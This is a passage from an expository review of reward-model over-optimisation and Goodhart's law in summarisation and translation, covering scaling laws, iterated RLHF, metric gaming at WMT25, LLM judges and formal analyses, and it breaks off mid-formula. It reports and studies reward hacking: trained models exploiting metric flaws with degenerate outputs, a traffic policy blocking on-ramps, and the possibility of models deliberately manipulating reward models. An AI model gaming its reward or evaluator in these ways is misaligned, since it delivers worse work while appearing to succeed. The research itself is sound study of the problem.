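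To address this, the team collected more comparisons. For the final reward model, labellers judged about 8,300 pairs of summaries written by two summarisers that had been trained against the earlier version. The new reward model could then learn from people's judgements of the summaries the earlier one had rewarded. The full set of comparisons took thousands of hours to label, and training the largest summariser took about 320 GPU-days.

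### A model in the place of people

People can judge only a few points along such a curve, because each point takes many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model. It compared pairs of answers to written instructions and always chose the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these choices. They then optimised a language model's answers to score higher on one of the smaller models, the *proxy*, and used the gold model to measure the true result.

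APRIL's simulations used the same design with a different user. In them, U* was the gold score, the perfect oracle made the choices, and the learned ranking was the proxy. Leo Gao and colleagues asked what happens as a system optimises such a proxy more and more strongly.

They describe the distance from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the gold score R, counted from the starting model's average, follows

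R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In both formulas, α is how much true quality each step away from the starting model would add if nothing went wrong, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as the distance grows. Leo Gao and colleagues attribute the shrinking mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. A larger β means an earlier and lower peak.

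For best-of-N, the formula puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α is three times β, the peak is at a distance of 7.4, or a KL of about 55. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

Invented values show how flat the best-of-N curve can be. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2:

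| N | KL | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Someone who generated 60,000 answers would end up with a slightly worse one than someone who stopped at 100. Leo Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to N = 60,000.

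### What moved the peak and what didn't

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score rose further before it fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, even large proxies did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxy, but training it four times on the same ones did not.

When the model being trained had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started with better answers and had less to gain. Both sizes peaked at almost the same KL, so the more capable model didn't exploit the proxy's flaws any sooner.

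At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with the KL penalty as without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it by hand. Leo Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. But it suggests that the penalties in the BLEU and ROUGE experiments protect a model by limiting how far it moves from its starting point, not by making the reward more accurate.

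The smooth curves are averages over many questions. On a single question, the selected answer can jump about, as it did for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?":

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked the right one, but with more it picked wrong ones that it scored higher. The gold model also scored the pothole higher than the sponge. Like U*, it is a stand-in for human judgement and has its own errors. Leo Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their experiment, which measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Their formulas describe how fast a proxy fails relative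 to the gold model it was trained to copy. Even a perfect copy of ROUGE, or of any other flawed measure, would make the same mistakes as the original.

### Retraining and more data

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar outputs, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of those outputs and retrain it, as Stiennon and colleagues did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human judges, compared new answers from the latest version of a small language model.

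After one round, the true score collapsed once the KL passed about 200, and ended below zero. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at a high KL. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the language model from its original state each time. Language models that continued from an over-optimised state often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method.

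More comparisons also bring smaller and smaller gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much true quality a system can gain from M comparisons if its KL from the starting model is at most K. In their simplified model, the limit is

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2*p*M)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and *p* is the chance that an answer from the comparisons is also relevant to a new request. The smaller of the two quantities in the brackets sets the limit. At first that is K, so moving further from the starting model helps. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and only very slowly. To double the useful K, a team has to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

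The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true score that best-of-N could reach grew in line with √(log M), which increases by only 40% over that range. The fit explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Log M fit almost as well, so the experiment is better evidence that the growth is slow than that it follows √(log M). The experiment also used the gold model in place of people throughout.

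### Whether the decline has to come

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and in selection among finished outputs. It argues that strong optimisation systematically drives a model towards whatever its evaluator can't detect.

That pattern is common but not universal. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain conditions the true score in best-of-N changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise and then fall, fall and then rise, only rise, or only fall. An error in the reward model does harm only if it favours some outputs over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every summary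 exactly one point too high, which still picks the same summary as the true score would.

Researchers want to predict which reward models will still work when optimised. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how often a reward model prefers the right answer, and reports that the results correlate highly with how well the reward model works in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Earlier tests were less reliable predictors. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with evaluation metrics such as ROUGE, describes several studies in which a reward model did well on a test but did not produce a good trained model. In one study, a reward model's worst results predicted its usefulness better than its average did, which makes sense if training exploits the reward model's weaknesses.

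For summaries, the evidence favours learning the reward from people. This produced better summaries than ROUGE in both direct comparisons, and quality held up longer as N grew, though it still fell eventually. Finding the N at which quality peaks still takes human judgement, or a trusted substitute, because the reward keeps rising both before and after the peak. Even HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' program for finding the best N automatically, needs a set of outputs with their true scores.

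## Neural metrics and language models as judges and targets

Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelling to train a reward model for summaries. Teams that can't collect that much data can use a score that others have already trained on human ratings, or have a language model judge the outputs. Both are now used for much of what APRIL used weighted ROUGE for. Machine translation offers good evidence of what happens when systems optimise these substitutes, because people rate competing systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT).

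### Metrics that learn from ratings

COMET and BLEURT, two widely used translation metrics, are language models trained to predict the scores people gave to earlier translations, much as Böhm and colleagues built their summary reward. The 2022 version of COMET learned mostly from ratings of WMT systems from 2017 to 2019, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. It takes the source text, the translation and a reference translation as input, while BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, needs no reference.

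Unlike ROUGE, neural metrics can give a high score to a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. But many teams use the same few metrics, so a flaw in one can affect many systems.

Developers can use a metric to pick training data, as a reward during training, or to select among finished translations. When they select with a metric that needs a reference, they face a problem, because a system in use has no reference to compare with. Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the system's own candidates as references. The system writes *n* translations *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and keeps the one with the highest average score against all of them:

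average score of *y* = (1/*n*) Σ M(*y*, *y*ⱼ)

Here M is the metric. The selected translation is the one most similar to the others according to M. If M needs no reference, selection is best-of-N.

### The same hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what metrics reward by training translation models to score well on them. After training each model in the ordinary way, they had it generate 12 candidates per sentence and made those with high metric scores more probable.

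When an English–German model was trained to maximise BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate very different sentences into the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and helpful staff and includes the non-existent word "hilfehilfsbereit". Two almost identical versions of this text made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations.

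BLEURT gave the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was the single letter "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." ROUGE would have given it zero each time. ROUGE's failures are fairly easy to predict from its formula, but nothing in BLEURT's design suggests that it would score a hotel review highly against unrelated references.

Yan and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. The English–German training texts contain many similar hotel reviews, so the model could easily produce such sentences. They suggest that BLEURT overrated these sentences because its own training data came from the same kind of translation texts, with many artificial examples added. If so, the metric had the same bias as the system it was used to grade.

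Another metric, BARTScore, scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Training on it led to a different failure, in which German–English translations repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

Training did not collapse with every metric. Training on COMET raised COMET by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, with no sign of a universal translation. Training on BLEURT also caused no collapse when the models translated into English. Even in the English–German case, COMET and a similar metric improved before the collapse. However, Yan and colleagues detected failures by looking for disagreement between metrics, so their method would miss a flaw that all the metrics share.

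They found two remedies. One was to mix in ordinary next-word training, as Paulus and colleagues had done with ROUGE, here with 40% to 60% of the total weight. The other was to add a second metric to the BLEURT reward, either COMET or BERTScore (which compares the meanings of individual words). The variety of the translations, measured by entropy, was 6.58 with BLEURT alone, about the same as for 96 equally common sentences. With either metric added, it rose to 11.55, the same as for the human translations and the maximum for 3,003 sentences.

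### Selecting with one metric and checking with others

A metric can also mislead without any training. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each text and selected one by MBR. They compared it with the *greedy* translation, which takes the most probable word at each step. These are average scores over 14 language pairs. MetricX, a learned metric from Google, estimates errors, so lower is better, while higher is better on the others:

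| Selection | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 26.4 |
| By MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 18.1 |
| By COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 23.2 |
| By BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 21.0 |
| By BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 27.1 |

Scores on each metric rose most when that metric was used for selection, but scores on other neural metrics often rose too. A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. Selecting with COMET-22 or BLEURT looks like a real gain by that test, since scores on three other neural metrics also rose.

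Human raters did not see that gain when they marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations selected with a single metric were generally no better than greedy translations, and in four cases they were significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored those translations as significantly better. Only one person rated each translation, but the same person rated every version of a passage, which makes the comparison fairer.

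In one passage, an online seller says that an order hasn't been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. It reads smoothly, and MetricX scored it better than the correct greedy translation (0.26 against 0.66, where lower is better), but the rater marked a serious error of meaning. A metric that doesn't use the source text can't check the translation against it. If many of the 128 candidates contain the same plausible mistake, MBR will favour it.

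Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that the selection mainly improved fluency, and that because newer systems are already fluent, nothing now offsets the loss of accuracy. The raters even scored the greedy translations above the professional references.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination included BLEU and other overlap scores alongside the neural metrics, and its translations received significantly higher human ratings than greedy translations. Metrics have different flaws, so a candidate that scores well because of a flaw in one metric tends to rank badly on the others. In the example about the order, COMET-22 and CometKiwi both scored the stock error below the greedy version.

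*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem under the name *metric interference*. Using COMET to select from 20 English–Chinese translations raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Between ordinary systems, a gain of more than one COMET point would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time. That rule doesn't hold here, because selecting with COMET inflated the COMET score.

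They then looked at individual translations. COMET and chrF, an overlap score based on character sequences, moved in the same direction on about 63% of them. On about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Comparing COMET with human scores from WMT 2024 showed the same kind of distortion.

Using a metric to choose training data did much less damage. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. When they used CometKiwi to choose the examples, all nine metrics improved over a random choice, and BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Here the metric affects the output only through what the model learns, so it can't select for the errors it overrates in each new translation.

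They also propose replacing the inflated COMET score with a predicted one. A program learns from unaffected systems which COMET score usually goes with a given set of scores on other metrics, then predicts the affected system's score from its results on those metrics. The corrected scores ranked translations more accurately than the leading metrics on most WMT 2024 language pairs, though the method depends on the other metrics being reasonably unaffected.

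### The automatic and human rankings at WMT 2025

In August 2025, the organisers of WMT published an automatic ranking of that year's systems before the human results were ready. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that some systems had been tuned on the metrics used to rank them. To reduce this risk, the ranking combined five scores for most language pairs. Three came from learned metrics (MetricX, XCOMET-XL and CometKiwi) and two from language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A) that judged the translations without a reference.

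A 7-billion-parameter system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. The human ratings appeared in November, in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs, while Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place in only two. The table lists seven pairs in which Shy-hunyuan-MT had won the automatic ranking. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and a range of ranks means that the ratings couldn't separate those places:

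| From English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank by people | Its human score | Gemini's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards. One was XCOMET-XXL, a larger version of a metric in the automatic ranking. The other was a score from the language model DeepSeek V3, which judged translations by the same method as the ranking's two judges. Kocmi and colleagues say this may explain the discrepancy. Combining five scores offers limited protection against such discrepancies if a system has been trained to maximise scores similar to several of them.

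Unlike in the hotel reviews, the metrics here overrated a system that was good. Among systems limited to public models of at most 20 billion parameters, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best in 10 language pairs. A translation researcher who separately scored 40 documents in Serbian gave it 85.8, close to Gemini's 87.4 and the human translator's 86.9. It is unclear whether the training improved its translations, because nobody rated the same model without that training.

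Another likely cause of the collapse in Egyptian Arabic is that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, and metrics such as CometKiwi are not given the language the user asked for. The judges' instructions did specify the language. GPT-4.1's five highest-scoring systems were also the human raters' top five machine systems, though in a different order. But GPT-4.1 gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75 out of 100, while the human raters gave it 3.

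The separate scores for English–Czech show how the learned metrics and the judges differed:

| System | XCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.574 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.639 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.565 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.576 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Laniqo | 0.608 | 69.9 | 66.1 |

Laniqo, a small system that selects its translations with metrics, had the second-highest XCOMET-XL score, but people placed it near the bottom of the 20 entries they rated. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, was much closer to the human rating of Laniqo, but it overrated its own translations relative to DeepSeek V3's. This isn't necessarily self-preference, because Command A, a model from a different company, scored GPT-4.1's translations highest. Two judges can make the same mistake, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

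The human scores are uncertain too. The English–Czech ratings are listed as coming from a single annotator, and the correlation between annotators for English–Chinese was only 0.23.

The organisers also relied mainly on automatic rank to choose which systems people would evaluate. The budget covered about 18 systems per language pair, so a good system with low automatic scores might never have reached a human rater. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submitted systems except obvious outliers.

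### Ranking systems and ranking translations

Lavie and colleagues used the same human ratings to test the metrics themselves. For ranking whole systems, they used a version of pairwise agreement that takes account of how certain each difference is. For ranking different translations of one passage, they used the share of pairs that the metric ordered correctly, including ties. These are averages over 14 language pairs:

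| Score | Uses a reference | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | No | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Optional | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Metric that sees only the translation | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

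Language models were the best at ranking systems, but the old overlap scores did better on single passages, and the passage result matters more for simulating a reader. The overlap scores had the advantage of a reference, though. When OpenAI's o3 model judged with a reference, in an entry called TASER-Ref, it scored 0.846 for systems and 0.549 for passages, both close to the best result.

CometKiwi-22, which developers use to select translations, did worse than a metric that uses neither the source nor the reference and so can't measure whether a translation is correct.

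Lavie and colleagues were surprised that BLEU and chrF did so well, since learned metrics had beaten both in recent years. The 2025 texts were longer and harder and covered more languages, which may have contributed, as may tuning on metrics. In an analysis of systems that "hill-climb" metrics, Lavie and colleagues recalculated the agreement for a selected group of systems. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while BLEU and chrF hardly changed. This would be expected if tuning had inflated the learned metrics but not the overlap scores. BLEU may have regained some of its value as a check because fewer developers now optimise it.

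### Language models as judges of summaries

A language model can judge a summary from the article and a written description of what to look for, so it needs neither a reference nor special training. Lawrence, Williamson and Shelton (2025), in *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too*, tested small models as judges of the SummEval summaries and measured the summary-level rank correlation with the experts' ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

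When Llama-3 8B scored the summaries directly, the correlation was 0.34. Lawrence and colleagues instead had the model first write five summaries of the article, from very bad to very good, and then compare the summary being judged with each of them. A formula turned its answers into a score. This raised the correlation to 0.37, and to 0.45 with the newer Llama-3.1 8B as judge.

BERTScore, which needs a reference but no judge, reached 0.35 on the same test, so small judges are only slightly better for news summaries. Their advantage was much larger for conversations, where many different replies can be good and a single reference is of little use. BERTScore reached at most 0.15 on conversations, while the best method with Llama-3 8B reached 0.49. The tests covered only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may agree with people more.

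The review by Oliva and colleagues also found that language models' ratings correlate better with human ratings than older metrics do, but the correlations are still low to moderate and vary a lot between methods. A model's score can change with the wording of the instructions, even when the quality being judged stays the same. In one study, asking the model to explain its ratings brought them closer to people's.

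Some of the errors are systematic. Oliva and colleagues cite studies in which judges favoured longer answers, polished but inaccurate ones, and text that resembled what the judge itself would write. A system can learn to exploit a consistent preference for length, so AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares chatbot answers, now corrects for it. A judge's preference for text like its own is harder to correct, and it matters most when the judge and the system are versions of the same model.

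Optimising a judge's score can produce the same drift as optimising a metric. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, to select among Chinese–English translations. Its average score for the selected translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. They had no human ratings for this experiment, so some of the improvement may have been real. Other researchers have made judges give high scores to answers with no useful content.

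### Simulated annotators with deliberate noise

In 2023, Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaFarm, which uses language models as simulated users to train chatbots, the same role that oracles play in APRIL. The team built 13 annotators from different models and instructions because real people differ. For training, they also reversed a quarter of the choices at random, which in APRIL's terms is a constant noisy oracle with *c* = 0.5.

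Without the added reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, compared with 66% for an individual person, and cost about a fiftieth as much. Similar agreement rates don't mean that they made the same mistakes as people. But Dubois and colleagues also trained models on real human choices and had people judge the results. The training methods ranked in almost the same order as in the simulation, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which is much stronger support than APRIL's three topics could give.

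The noise affected whether the simulation reproduced over-optimisation. With human choices, chatbot quality rose and then fell as training pushed the reward higher, and the varied, noisy annotators reproduced this pattern. The fall did not appear when a single GPT-4 prompt made all the choices, so a developer relying on that simulation would have seen no reason to stop training.

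## Why a score that agrees with people can mislead once it is the target

In AlpacaFarm, as in the experiments with summaries, a score that agreed fairly well with people led to worse text when training pushed it too high. This is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," dates from the 1990s.

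The slogan doesn't explain why ROUGE ruined some summaries and left others readable. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four types:

- *Regressional*: picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone raises the score in a way that doesn't affect the goal.
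- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals takes advantage of the score.

Several types can occur together, and some do much more damage than others.

### The best of N by a noisy score

Suppose the proxy and true quality are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the proxy. If we measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and their correlation is ρ, summaries with a proxy score of *z* have an average quality of ρ*z*. Best-of-N therefore gives

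gain in quality = ρ × expected highest of N proxy scores

The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. If the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, picking the summary with the highest score raises expected quality by only 0.75 standard deviations, while picking by quality itself would raise it by 2.51. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for ROUGE, since ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of .290 with the ratings that Böhm and colleagues used.

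This is disappointing, but on average it does no harm. A single pick can still be bad, and in this example about one in five is worse than an average summary. More candidates help slowly. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest score:

(0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

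With 100 million candidates it comes to 5.7, for a quality gain of 1.7. The average never turns down.

Leo Gao and colleagues describe the same effect by treating the proxy as quality plus independent noise. At ρ = 0.3, the noise has about ten times the variance of quality, so most of a high score is luck. They point out that if this noise were the only problem, the true score could only rise with the proxy. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so something besides noise must have caused the fall.

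Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when proxy and goal are jointly normal, their correlation among the selected outputs goes to zero as selection gets stricter, even though the goal keeps improving. They call this *benign*. If the overall correlation is 0.3, it is only about 0.11 among the top 2% of summaries by proxy score. So a weak correlation among high-scoring summaries, a worry since Peyrard's 2019 study, doesn't show by itself that further optimisation would do harm.

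### Heavy-tailed errors

The result changes if the score is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavy enough compared with that of quality, the average quality of outputs above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. A huge score then almost always comes from a huge error, so it is not evidence of quality. If the error is light-tailed, average quality keeps rising with the threshold, as in the normal case.

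They also prove that a KL penalty can't prevent this. Suppose ordinary outputs score around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but one output in a million gets an absurd 1,000. A model that learns to produce such outputs 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10, though the other 99% of its outputs are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 for picking the better of two ordinary outputs.

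Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found none. The larger model's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

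Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the declines that Leo Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which a score is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and yet the highest scores all end up going to middling outputs. Average quality then levels off at 1 instead of rising without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the better a middling output is, the smaller the error it needs to reach a very high score.)

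When a score's errors depend on quality, selecting for high scores can also be harmful rather than just useless. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the useless case the *weak* form of the law and the harmful case the *strong* form. In a heavy-tailed example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors go with low quality, so selecting only very high scores drives quality to its minimum. For one setting of their formula, doubling the score threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter.

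ROUGE runs from 0 to 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. If training on it makes summaries worse than before, the likely reason is that the summaries it overrates most are also bad.

### Qualities the score leaves out

One way this happens is that the score measures only part of what readers want. Suppose a summary has content *c* and readability *r*, neither below zero, and

score = *c*

quality = *c* + 2*r*

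*c*² + *r*² ≤ 1

The last line is a limit on effort. If researchers test the score on summaries that divide effort equally between the two and differ only in the total, then *c* = *r* and quality is always 3*c*. Score and quality have a perfect correlation of 1. The best of these summaries has *c* = *r* = 0.71. Beyond that point, a higher score requires taking effort away from readability:

| Score (*c*) | Readability (*r*) | Quality |
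|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last hundredth of the score lowers quality more than the first tenth does. Quality can also rise before it falls. A system that starts at *c* = *r* = 0.5, with some effort unused, has a quality of 1.5. It can raise *c* to 0.87 without changing readability, which raises quality to 1.87. Raising the score further reduces readability, and quality ends at 1.

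The summariser that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone fits this pattern. Its summaries scored higher but were much less readable. The limited resource was probably space, because words added for a likely match left less room to finish sentences. The example doesn't explain why relevance fell too, but ROUGE-L counts matching words rather than content, and readers can't get much content from fragments.

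Adding a measure of readability to the score helps a lot, even if it is badly weighted. If the score is *c* + 0.5*r*, which gives readability a quarter of the weight it should have, the highest-scoring summary has a quality of 1.79. The next-word loss in the mixed training of 2017 may have worked the same way.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses the general case, in which a person cares about several attributes and the reward covers only some of them. It gives exact conditions under which endless optimisation makes the overall result arbitrarily bad, and also shows that updating the reward over time can lead to better results. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited set of measurements must put too little effort into the qualities they omit.

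### Leaving the range of the evidence

A score can also fail because the system starts producing kinds of output for which nobody has checked the score against human judgement. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, compares this to extending a curve beyond the data.

Suppose quality depends on a summary's length in words, L, as L − L²/200. Among summaries of 20 to 60 words, longer ones are better, and the correlation between length and quality is above 0.99, so length would look like a very good proxy. But quality peaks at 100 words and falls back to zero at 200. A curve fitted to the short summaries barely shows this decline, because the squared term has little effect in that range. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. They distinguish it from a *change in regime*, where the relationship itself is different in the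 new range, as when wind speeds exceed what an instrument can measure.

When Jiang and colleagues rewarded a model for the plain share of keywords, it learned to write extremely long answers. Similarly, the early validation studies gave little evidence of how ROUGE scores broken sentences, because the summaries they used were mostly extracts, which contain hardly any.

Leo Gao and colleagues class the effect behind β in their formulas as mostly extremal, which suggests why retraining a reward model on new outputs helps. If α and β stay the same and a system covers a distance *d* in *k* equal steps, with a new reward model at each step, their formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra true gain of

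β*d* log *k*

The new comparisons extend the range in which the reward model is reliable, but they don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which α accounts for.

### Errors that a system can reuse

Some scoring errors are repeatable, unlike random errors, which differ from one output to the next. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a phrase that always wins an undeserved top score. Best-of-10 will pick such an output about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can train the model to put the phrase in every output. The hotel review was an error of this kind, since BLEURT scored it highly for almost any source sentence. Stiennon and colleagues mention that their KL penalty discourages a model from collapsing into a single kind of output, as well as keeping its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

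Part of the problem is causal Goodhart, in which raising a measure doesn't improve the goal it correlates with. Good summaries tend to share names and phrases with a reference because both writers chose the same events. A program can insert those phrases without working out which events matter, and this raises the score without improving the summary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

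The adversarial type requires someone with goals of their own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Translation contests create a milder incentive, because developers who want to place high in an automatic ranking have a reason to train on its metrics. Training a summariser on ROUGE can inflate its score without any such motive, because training strengthens whatever scores well. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

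### What staying close can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define *reward hacking* relative to a *base policy*, such as a summariser before reinforcement learning. A score counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the base policy's outputs. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

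One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars. Average speed is a good proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. A policy trained to raise average speed made the self-driving cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars stuck behind them never got on.

An earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues in 2022, was so strict that only a rescaled version of the true reward counted as unhackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition and proves that, under its assumptions, a reward repaired by its method is unhackable by that definition.

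Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the true gain. With both gains in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards, it is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²))

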